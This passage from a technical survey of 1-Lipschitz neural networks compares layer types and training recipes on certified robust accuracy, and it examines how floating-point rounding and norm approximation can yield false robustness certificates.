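According to the paper's main theorem, if the negatives fill the space around the data except for a gap of width $2m$, the 1-Lipschitz function with the lowest expected loss is the signed distance plus $m$. In general, this holds exactly only in the limit of large $\lambda$, although the theorem as printed covers every $\lambda>0$. For example, suppose the data are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, with 10% of the negatives on the left and 90% on the right. Raising this function's scores on the left by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the loss by $0.5\delta$ on the data and raises it by $0.1\delta$ on the negatives. The margin penalty grows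 only by order $\lambda\delta^2$, so the total loss falls when $\delta$ is small enough.

The experiments measured AUROC, the probability that a normal example scores higher than an anomaly, which is 50% for random guessing. AUROC averaged 95.5% on MNIST, with each digit in turn as the normal class, compared with 94.8% for Deep SVDD, an established neural method. Certified AUROC for perturbations of length up to 36/255 was 78.4%. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC was 57.4%, below Deep SVDD's 64.8%, and certified AUROC at the same radius was 38.4%. On photographs of cats and dogs, AUROC barely exceeded 55%. The paper suggests that Euclidean distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how unusual a photograph is, a problem that even an exact signed distance would not correct.

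Computer graphics applications need the Euclidean distance itself. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) represents shapes with 20 SDP-based Lipschitz layers of width 128, about 330,000 parameters. A renderer that follows a ray towards a surface can advance by the value of a 1-Lipschitz score without passing through the surface, and the closer the slope is to 1, the fewer steps it needs.

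## Which layers certify the most inputs in experiments?

No type of layer has the highest certified robust accuracy (CRA) in every experiment. When researchers change only the layer, CRA usually changes by a few percentage points, and orthogonal and non-orthogonal layers both rank near the top. Changing the loss, training data or network size can affect CRA as much or more.

### What a fair test holds fixed

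Published results do not isolate the effect of the layer. On CIFAR-10, Trockman and Kolter's large Cayley network has 21 million parameters and a CRA of 61.4% at radius 36/255. The largest network of convex potential layers (CPL) has 236 million parameters and reaches 64.4%. The three-point gap could come from the layers, the network size or the training. A fair test uses the same architecture, loss and data for every layer. It must also specify how to match computing requirements, because two layers with the same number of parameters can differ tenfold in training time. Brau and colleagues do not rank the layers in their 2026 tutorial because the best choice depends on memory, available compute, architecture and target radius.

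Lai and colleagues separated some of these effects in an ImageNet experiment. They started from LiResNet, which had a CRA of 35.3% at 36/255, and made three changes in turn. A new loss raised CRA to 36.6%, a norm-preserving pooling layer raised it to 37.1%, and orthogonal block reflector (BRO) convolutions raised it to 37.6%. The loss accounts for more than half of the total gain.

Losses for Lipschitz-bounded networks differ in how hard they push for large margins. Prach and Lampert's version of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, subtracts an offset $m$ from the correct class's score and divides every score by a temperature $t$:

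$$\ell=-t\,\log\frac{\exp((F_y-m)/t)}{\exp((F_y-m)/t)+\sum_{j\ne y}\exp(F_j/t)}.$$

The offset $m$ sets the target margin, and the temperature $t$ controls how much the loss falls as the margin grows beyond it. With two classes, $m=0.4$ and a correct class that leads by 1.4, the loss falls at a rate of 0.018 per unit of additional lead if $t=0.25$, but 0.27 if $t=1$. A high temperature therefore improves CRA at large radii, though Brau and colleagues note that it lowers ordinary accuracy.

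The logit annealing loss that Lai and colleagues introduced multiplies this loss by $(1-p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the fraction inside the logarithm and $\beta$ is a positive exponent. Images with large margins then have almost no influence on training. Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz-bounded network has too little capacity to widen every margin at once. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added term that rewards larger margins without limit, and 0.284 with logit annealing. EMMA, the loss used for LiResNet and LipNeXt, raises each incorrect class's score only as far as the target radius requires. These losses favour different radii, so the ranking of networks can change with the radius.

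Extra training images have a larger effect. Several recent papers add images generated by diffusion models to resemble the training set. With these images, LiResNet's CRA rose from 69.8% to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 (4 million images), from 40.2% to 48.4% on CIFAR-100 (1 million) and from 35.3% to 38.4% on ImageNet (2 million). Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to CRA. Adding 4 million images to the original 50,000 is more than six doublings, which at that rate would have added about 30 points instead of eight. Either generated images help much less than real ones, or the gain per doubling shrinks as the dataset grows.

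### Seven layers with equal training time

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues) gave every layer the same training time instead of the same number of passes through the data. It trained seven methods in four network sizes, from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters, for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU. All runs used the same architecture, optimizer and loss. MaxMin followed every layer, even CPL and the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), which already contain an activation, because this worked better in preliminary experiments. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, a random search over short runs chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave the highest CRA at 36/255 on held-out training images.

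The trained convolutions in this architecture are all square. The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* shows that the network widens only once, by adding channels of zeros to the image, and narrows by dropping channels. Any loss of gradient in the widening step is therefore the same for every method, so the results compare square layers and provide little evidence about the width limit.

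The table gives each method's best CRA at 36/255 across all sizes after 24 hours. Imagenette contains images from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, used here at 256×256 pixels.

| Layer | Type | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Orthogonal | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | Residual | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | Orthogonal | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | Not reported |
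| SLL | Residual | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | Rescaled | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | Orthogonal | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | Orthogonal | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

Orthogonal layers rank both first and last on CIFAR-10, so orthogonality alone doesn't predict the ranking. The Imagenette figures are high partly because a perturbation of length 36/255 is small for images of that size. According to the appendix, it is equivalent to changing about 1% of the pixels by one brightness step.

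Prach and colleagues offer a different explanation for the ranking. SOC, CPL and SLL, which generally did best, all add something to their input, as a residual connection does. AOL and LOT, which start training as the identity, came next. BCOP and Cayley have neither feature. Prach and colleagues suggest that these features matter because of how MaxMin works. If the layer between two MaxMin activations is the identity, the pairs are already sorted when they reach the second activation, so it changes nothing. A random orthogonal layer mixes the values again, so each activation can bring different inputs closer together. SLL fits this explanation poorly, since it trails AOL on three of the four datasets. Starting Cayley or BCOP layers at the identity would test the explanation.

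The comparison found no evidence that AOL, CPL or SLL suffer from vanishing gradients, although none of them has to preserve gradient norms. Sandwich layers did, so Prach and colleagues left them out of the main results. In a small test network described in the appendix, the gradient norm was 0.18 at the last linear layer and 0.0000003 at the first convolution. It shrank by a factor of 10 to 15 in each block of five convolutions, so a typical layer kept about 60% of it. The setup may partly explain this, because Wang and Manchester's own Sandwich network reached 35.3% CRA on CIFAR-100 with 26 million parameters, about the same as published SOC and LOT networks of similar size.

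### What the time limit favours

In two hours, a medium-sized network could train on CIFAR-10 for 522 epochs with CPL, 367 with AOL, 353 with SLL, 201 with SOC, 94 with BCOP, 70 with Cayley and only 11 with LOT. A time limit therefore puts slow layers at the greatest disadvantage in large networks. LOT's CRA on CIFAR-10 fell from 64.6% in the small network, which completed about 800 epochs in 24 hours, to 58.7% in the medium one, which completed about 130.

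SOC and LOT are both relatively slow but among the best methods, so Prach and colleagues reject the idea that slow methods do worse merely because they train for fewer passes. The results on small networks support them, since LOT slightly outperformed CPL with less than a tenth as many passes. The time limit probably has more effect on which network size suits a method than on the best result the method can reach.

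Memory imposes a similar limit. LOT, Cayley and BCOP needed much more training memory as the networks grew, and the largest LOT network didn't fit in 80 GB. At inference, CPL and SLL need two convolutions per layer, while AOL and BCOP need one.

Based on all these measurements, Prach and colleagues recommended CPL for general use, SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when inference must be fast. Their timings predate the faster versions of BCOP and SOC in the Orthogonium library, so their advice about computing power and speed may no longer hold.

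### One recipe, seven convolutions

Lai and colleagues kept a strong recent training recipe fixed and replaced only the convolutions in the main part of LiResNet. They trained all the networks with logit annealing and generated images. In the table, "norm-regularized" refers to LiResNet's own convolution. Power iteration estimates the norm of this convolution, and training keeps it under control.

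| Convolution | Layers replaced | Parameters | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 12 | 68M | 78.3% | 54.5% | 49.1% |
| SOC | 12 | 83M | 78.2% | 54.1% | 48.9% |
| Norm-regularized | 12 | 83M | 78.1% | 54.2% | 48.9% |
| Cayley | 6 | 68M | 77.7% | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| SLL | 12 | 83M | 76.8% | 53.3% | 47.6% |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68M | 76.6% | 53.3% | 47.4% |
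| LOT | 2 | 59M | 76.4% | 52.2% | 47.6% |

CRA on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 varies by only 1.9 points across the seven convolutions. BRO scores highest, but it beats the norm-regularized convolution by just 20 images out of 10,000. With only one result per network, a difference that small could be due to chance in training.

The bottom of the table is also hard to interpret because the networks differ in depth. LOT had only two layers because more would not fit in memory. When Lai and colleagues compared SOC, LOT and BRO in LipConvnets of equal depth and width, LOT performed about as well as the other two. In the narrowest version, its CRA on CIFAR-100 at 36/255 was 35.5%, compared with 35.4% for BRO and 34.7% for SOC. In the widest version, BRO led with 36.7%, followed by LOT at 36.1% and SOC at 35.5%. LOT's last place in the LiResNet comparison therefore probably reflects its memory use more than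 the quality of its layers.

The norm-regularized result is the strongest evidence here against the claim that competitive CRA requires orthogonal convolutions. Nothing forces the norm-regularized network's convolutions to keep their smaller singular values at 1, yet it certifies almost exactly as many images as the best orthogonal networks.

The result doesn't show that a network can do without orthogonality. Replacing 12 convolutions with 6 removes about 15 million parameters, so the 12 hold about 30 million of the network's 83 million. The rest of the network is the same in every row. Some of those remaining layers are probably orthogonal, because the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* lists this version of LiResNet under the Cholesky method's name. LiResNet's identity shortcuts may also keep its convolutions close to orthogonal. Measuring all the convolutions' singular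 values after training would show how far they are from orthogonal.

### LipNeXt at moderate size

LipNeXt, the 2026 architecture built from square orthogonal matrices and shifts, has the highest CRA at 36/255 among the networks that Hu and colleagues compare. Each table cell gives ordinary accuracy, CRA at 36/255 and CRA at 108/255, in percent. None of these networks used generated images.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
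|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136M | 71.6 / 64.0 / 49.0 | 43.7 / 33.7 / 20.7 | Not reported |
| SLL X-Large | 236M (1.1B on Tiny ImageNet) | 73.3 / 64.8 / 47.1 | 47.8 / 36.7 / 22.2 | 32.1 / 23.2 / 12.0 |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 / 69.8 / 42.9 | 53.0 / 40.2 / 19.2 | 40.9 / 26.2 / 8.9 |
| BRONet | 68M (75M on Tiny ImageNet) | 81.6 / 70.6 / 42.5 | 54.3 / 40.2 / 20.3 | 41.2 / 29.0 / 12.1 |
| LipNeXt, 1,024 channels | 64M | 81.5 / 71.2 / 45.9 | 53.3 / 41.3 / 21.8 | 42.5 / 32.0 / 15.2 |
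| LipNeXt, 2,048 channels | 256M | 85.0 / 73.2 / 43.3 | 57.4 / 44.1 / 22.2 | 45.5 / 35.0 / 18.0 |

The smaller LipNeXt is about the size of BRONet, Lai and colleagues' network of BRO layers, so this is the fairest comparison in the table. LipNeXt's CRA at 36/255 is higher by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny ImageNet, although its ordinary accuracy is slightly lower on the first two. The networks differ in their losses as well as their layers, since LipNeXt uses EMMA and BRONet uses logit annealing. LipNeXt's activation matters less than its size. In the larger CIFAR-10 network, replacing the default β-Abs with MaxMin lowered CRA at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.7%.

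AOL still has the highest CRA on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 (49.0%) if SLL's is 47.1%, as both Lai et al. and Hu et al. report. The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* gives 51.3% for SLL, which would put SLL ahead. AOL's ordinary accuracy is about 10 points below that of the smaller LipNeXt.

AOL's strength at large radii probably comes more from its training than from its rescaling. SLL uses the same kind of rescaling, but when trained with the common recipe it had a CRA of 53.3% at 108/255, lower than BRO, Cayley, SOC and the norm-regularized convolution. With the help of generated images, every network in that comparison exceeded AOL's 49.0% at this radius, and all had an ordinary accuracy above 85%.

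Larger LipNeXt networks also need extra data. Without it, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised CRA on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 but lowered it at 108/255, and further growth improved ordinary accuracy but reduced CRA. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. With generated images, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 81.7% CRA at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, and 63.6% and 55.2% on CIFAR-100. BRO's best CRA with generated images was 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 49.1% on CIFAR-100, from a network less than a seventh of that size.

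### ImageNet and billions of parameters

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each of two test radii, with a maximum training radius 1.5 times as large. The two pairs of results in each LipNeXt row therefore come from different networks.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per epoch | Accuracy / CRA at 36/255 | Accuracy / CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
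| LiResNet | 51M | No | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86M | No | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | Not reported |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | Not reported | 52.3% / 40.7% | Not reported |
| LipNeXt, 4,096 channels | 1B | No | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 5,792 channels | 2B | No | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At a radius of 36/255, the larger LipNeXt's CRA is 3.6 points higher than that of BRONet trained on the same data. Adding generated images to BRONet's training data raises its CRA by 3.1 points, which cuts the lead to 0.5 points. LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as this BRONet, and its ordinary accuracy is 4.7 points higher. Hu and colleagues report no ImageNet run that trains LipNeXt with generated images.

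LipNeXt leads LiResNet by 8.2 points at radius 1, but it has 40 times as many parameters, so the lead can't be credited to the layers alone. Widening LipNeXt, with no other change, added a comparable 7.1 points in the earlier test on 400 ImageNet classes. Adding depth helped less in that test. At 2,048 channels, CRA rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, then fell to 26.8% with 128.

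Orthogonal layers do contribute indirectly, by making networks of this size practical to train. On one machine with eight H100 processors, the billion-parameter LipNeXt finished an epoch faster than the 86-million-parameter BRONet. Part of LipNeXt's speed comes from training in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory and time. LiResNet can't train reliably in bfloat16 because its norm estimates occasionally overflow, so Hu and colleagues had to use 32-bit numbers. The time per epoch also doesn't account for how many epochs each network needs.

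### A test on object detection

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) extends Lipschitz control from classification to object detection, where a network has to draw a box around each object in an image and name it. It modifies SSD, an established detector, by constraining its convolutions and replacing ReLU with GroupSort.

LipSSD offers no certificates. The part of the network that positions the boxes is unconstrained, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz-bounded networks can perform regression. Matching boxes to objects and removing duplicates also make a guarantee harder. Certificates do exist for networks that label every pixel of an image. The experiment also provides little evidence about exact orthogonality, because most of LipSSD's convolutions use reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO), which generally produces only approximately orthogonal layers.

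A second version, SLipSSD, multiplies each convolution's output by $\sqrt{\text{outputs}/\text{inputs}}$, where outputs and inputs are counted per position. This compensates for widening but loosens the Lipschitz bound.

The experiments measured mAP@50, a detection score averaged over object classes. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area of their union. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores under several attacks, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3 on Pascal VOC and up to 1 on the other datasets.

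| Dataset | Network | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (20 kinds of object) | SSD | 78.7 | 0.0–2.6 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.0–40.0 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6–52.0 |
| KITTI (road scenes) | SSD | 79.8 | 20.9–34.8 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8–76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3–76.4 |
| LARD (airport runways) | SSD | 95.1 | 1.6–16.0 |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 15.4–34.8 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 20.3–47.7 |

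On KITTI and LARD, the constrained detectors lost at most 3 points without an attack and did much better under attack. On the more varied Pascal VOC images, LipSSD lost 22 points. Lébé and colleagues suggest that larger networks or pretraining might close this gap. The orthogonality constraints prevented the detectors from starting with existing pretrained weights, and training took about twice as long as for SSD. Stronger attacks could lower all the scores in the last column.

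Lipschitz control also complemented adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. On Pascal VOC, with perturbations up to length 5, adversarially trained SLipSSD scored slightly lower than adversarially trained SSD against the two attacks used in training. SLipSSD scored higher against all four attacks that neither network had trained on, by up to 15 points (53.7 compared with 38.4).

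## Do the certificates survive approximation and rounding?

The proofs behind Lipschitz certificates assume exact real arithmetic. A deployed network stops its iterations early, truncates infinite series and rounds every result to a fixed number of binary digits. A layer designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore ends up with a constant slightly above or below 1.

A norm slightly below 1 only makes the stated radius smaller than it could be, but a norm above 1 can make it too large. Small excesses also multiply with depth. Fifty layers with norm 1.001 have the product

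$$1.001^{50}\approx1.051,$$

so a certificate that uses $L=1$ overstates the radius by about 5% relative to what this bound supports. An evaluation at radius 36/255, or 0.141, would then count every correctly classified image with a computed radius between 0.141 and 0.148 as certified, without a valid proof.

### Truncated iterations and series

Apart from rounding, stopping Björck iteration early can only make the stated radius too small. One step maps each singular value $\sigma$ to $1.5\sigma-0.5\sigma^3$, which has an absolute value of at most 1 when $\sigma$ is between 0 and 2, so the norm is at most 1 after one step even if the initial scaling left it as high as 2. The scaling still matters because the iteration diverges from any singular value above $\sqrt5\approx2.24$.

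The norm of a skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) layer can be above or below 1, depending on where its exponential series is cut off. If the series stops after the $A^m$ term, the error is at most $\|A\|^{m+1}/(m+1)!$, so the layer's norm is at most 1 plus that amount. The table gives the factor by which the truncated series scales vectors in a plane that the full exponential would rotate by 1 radian.

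| Last term kept | Stretch | Effect on the stated radius |
|---|---|---|
| $A^2$ | 1.118 | Too large |
| $A^3$ | 0.972 | Too small |
| $A^4$ | 0.994 | Too small |
| $A^5$ | 1.0009 | Too large |
| $A^6$ | 1.00015 | Too large |

Over fifty layers, the excess could reach 4.6% with $m=5$ and 0.8% with $m=6$. The Orthogonium library uses three or four steps, which is safer in this respect. The norm stays at or below 1 as long as $\|A\|\le\sqrt3$ with three steps, or $\|A\|\le\sqrt8$ with four.

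LipNeXt's optimizer truncates the same series, but only its quadratic approximation can raise a matrix's norm above 1, because the cubic and quartic ones shrink vectors. Each update stretches a vector by at most two parts in ten million, so even if all 196 updates in a CIFAR-10 epoch stretched the same direction, the norm would rise by only about 0.004%. A LipNeXt block applies three orthogonal matrices, so the product of their norms over 32 blocks would exceed 1 by at most about 0.4%. The correction at the end of each epoch removes this drift, so it matters mainly for weights saved mid-epoch.

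### Padding that differs from the proof

The Fourier method for finding a convolution's norm assumes circular padding. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) point out that it fails for zero padding because the convolution's matrix then has a different structure.

The difference can make the stated radius too large. On a circle of length 3, the kernel $(2,-1,2)/3$ has the matrix on the left, which is orthogonal. With zero padding, the same kernel has the matrix on the right:

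$$\frac13\begin{pmatrix}-1&2&2\\2&-1&2\\2&2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac13\begin{pmatrix}-1&2&0\\2&-1&2\\0&2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix has norm 1.28, so a certificate based on the circular norm would overstate the radius by up to 28% for this one layer. The example is extreme because the signal is short. Longer signals have more closely spaced frequencies, which leave less room for a peak between them.

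A zero-padded convolution with a $k\times k$ kernel is a cropped part of the circular convolution on an image $k-1$ pixels wider and higher, so the circular norm at that larger size is an upper bound on its norm. Kernels built by block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP) need no such check, because they are orthogonal at every frequency. Zero padding can only lower their norm, so the stated radius remains valid but may be smaller than necessary.

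### Why power iteration is the riskier method

Power iteration estimates a matrix's norm as $\|Wv\|$ for a unit vector $v$. This value can't exceed $\|W\|$, so stopping early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the certified radius. If the estimate is 0.999 and the true norm is 1, dividing $W$ by the estimate leaves a norm of about 1.001, as in the fifty-layer example.

Convex potential layers magnify this error. Their step size is $2/\|W\|^2$, so an estimate that is 1% too low allows the layer to stretch distances by

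$$\frac{2}{0.99^2}-1\approx1.041.$$

The excess is about four times the error in the estimate.

Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced for this purpose, approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix $M$ with $M^\top M$, which squares every singular value. After $k$ rounds, it takes the Frobenius norm and undoes the squaring with a root:

$$\|W\|\;\le\;\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i^{\,2^{k+1}}\Big)^{1/2^{k+1}}.$$

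The sum includes the largest singular value, and the other terms can only add to it, so the result is an upper bound after every round. As $k$ grows, the largest term dominates and the bound approaches the true norm. The table shows both methods applied to the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ from earlier sections, whose norm is 1.6180. Power iteration starts from $(1,0)$.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
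|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.7321 |
| 1 | 1.5811 | 1.6266 |
| 2 | 1.6172 | 1.6181 |

In Delattre and colleagues' comparison, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical accuracy in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000 rounds and varied more between runs. Each round of Gram iteration takes more computation because it multiplies matrices instead of applying a matrix to a vector. For a circular convolution, Gram iteration runs on the matrix at each frequency and takes the largest result.

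Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layers use a closed formula, so only rounding can raise their norm above 1. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) proves another bound for convolutions, valid for any padding and image size. This bound uses a norm defined as a maximum over vectors, so an incomplete search would underestimate the norm.

### A formally verified certifier

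A certifier's code can be wrong even when the mathematics behind it is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe a certifier they wrote in Dafny, a language that checks proofs about programs. They proved that if the program certifies a vector of scores at radius $\epsilon$, no input change of length up to $\epsilon$ can alter the predicted class.

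The program computes a Lipschitz bound for the gap between each pair of classes, then compares the bounds with the gaps for each image. It uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. To keep the fractions manageable, it truncates the entries in Gram iteration to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. Its square-root routine approaches the answer from above. The proof takes some standard facts about matrices as axioms, and it covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

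Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the published GloRo code:

- **Small weights.** The power iteration code adds $10^{-9}$ to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid division by zero. When the length is much smaller than that, the vector shrinks at every round and the estimated norm becomes too low.
- **Tied scores.** The code certifies any input whose class scores are all equal, at every radius. Such an input lies on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for one by gradient descent.
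- **Rounding to zero.** With extremely small weights, floating-point rounding makes the computed Lipschitz constants zero, so the code certifies every output at every radius.

To demonstrate the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no protection against attacks. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, so the network's true Lipschitz constant barely changed, but the estimate of it became very small. The GloRo code reported that the network classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly and robustly at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified, so at most 1,318 test images could have been robust.

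The flaws don't invalidate GloRo's theory, and its unverified code gave results similar to the verified program's on normally trained networks. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's code. The verified program's certified robust accuracy was 95.40% on that network, 0.01 percentage points lower than GloRo's, and 35.95% on a CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.141, 0.22 points lower.

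Exact fractions make the Lipschitz bounds slow to compute. The computation took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one. Certifying an image afterwards took about 8 milliseconds.

### Rounding inside the network

Tobler and colleagues proved their theorem for a network that computes with real numbers, and they acknowledged that actual networks don't. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) showed that this difference can produce false certificates even when the certifier itself makes no rounding errors.

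Murray first searched very close to decision boundaries. For each of three networks run in float32, the common 32-bit format, he found 30 inputs that the verified program certified even though another input within the certified radius changed the prediction. These radii were only about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$. In float16, they ranged from about $4\times10^{-4}$ to $9\times10^{-3}$. A separate search over ordinary 8-bit images, at the radii normally used to evaluate these networks, found no false certificate for any test image.

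An attacker who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added one million to every value in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled it with biases in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this leaves the scores almost unchanged. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most digits of the small differences that determine the class. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the verified program certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. After similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Murray refuted 204 and 370 certificates, respectively.

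A larger Lipschitz constant can't correct this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead bounds the rounding error separately, layer by layer. His method certifies an image only if, for every rival class $j$,

$$\text{computed gap}_j\;>\;L_j\epsilon+E_j(x)+E_j(\text{ball}),$$

where $L_j$ bounds how fast the gap can change. $E_j(x)$ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the image itself, and $E_j(\text{ball})$ does so at every input within distance $\epsilon$. Both terms are necessary because the proof moves from the computed gap to the exact one at $x$, applies the Lipschitz bound, and then returns to the computed gap at the perturbed input. The method also checks that no intermediate value overflows.

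Lower precision makes these error bounds much larger. They are useful only when the number of inputs to a layer times the format's relative rounding error is far below 1. For 1,024 inputs, this product is 0.00006 in float32, 0.5 in float16 and 4 in bfloat16, which LipNeXt uses for training. Hardware that accumulates sums in a wider format would have smaller errors.

Storing weights in bfloat16 also disturbs their orthogonality. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers, a large orthogonal matrix has a norm of about 1.002 after rounding, and the product of these norms over fifty layers is about 1.1. The certificate has to be computed from the rounded weights, because a bound for the original matrices doesn't cover them.

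### What a sound evaluation should do

An evaluation should start from the weights exactly as the finished network stores them, convert them to float64 and compute a proved upper bound for each layer, with the deployed padding and image size. For a matrix meant to be orthogonal, one simple bound is

$$\|W\|^2\;\le\;1+\|W^\top W-I\|_F.$$

If $W$ has 1,024 columns and no entry of $W^\top W-I$ exceeds $10^{-7}$ in size, this gives $\|W\|\le1.00005$, and fifty such layers raise the Lipschitz bound by less than 0.3%. Gram iteration gives a looser bound here, because many equal singular values contribute to its sum. Even after 12 rounds, it bounds the norm of an orthogonal matrix of this size by 1.0008, which adds about 4% over fifty layers. It is more useful when a few singular values dominate.

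The certificate should then divide the margin by $\sqrt2$ times the product of these bounds, rather than assume the product is 1. The bounds must also allow for rounding. Computing them with exact fractions avoids rounding error but is slow. Murray's float64 version of Gram iteration tracks the rounding error, and he proved that it never underestimates the norm. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) proposes interval arithmetic for the certificate's calculation. Each operation returns a range certain to contain the exact result, and the program reports the lower end of the final range as the radius.

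Simple tests can also expose faulty code. The *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* measures how widely a batch of images is spread around its average after each layer. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase this spread, but the published code for explicitly constructed orthogonal (ECO) convolutions did, and power iteration confirmed that individual layers had norms different from 1. The comparison therefore left ECO out of its main results. A power iteration estimate clearly above 1 proves that a layer breaks its limit, but an estimate below 1 doesn't prove that the layer stays within it.

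Finally, the evaluation should state the network's number format and subtract a bound on the network's rounding error from the margin. Murray's check subtracted such a bound in milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate that his counterexamples had refuted. In float32, the check reduced CRA only slightly except on the CIFAR-10 network, where comparing the network's float32 values with a float64 run before deployment recovered most of the loss.
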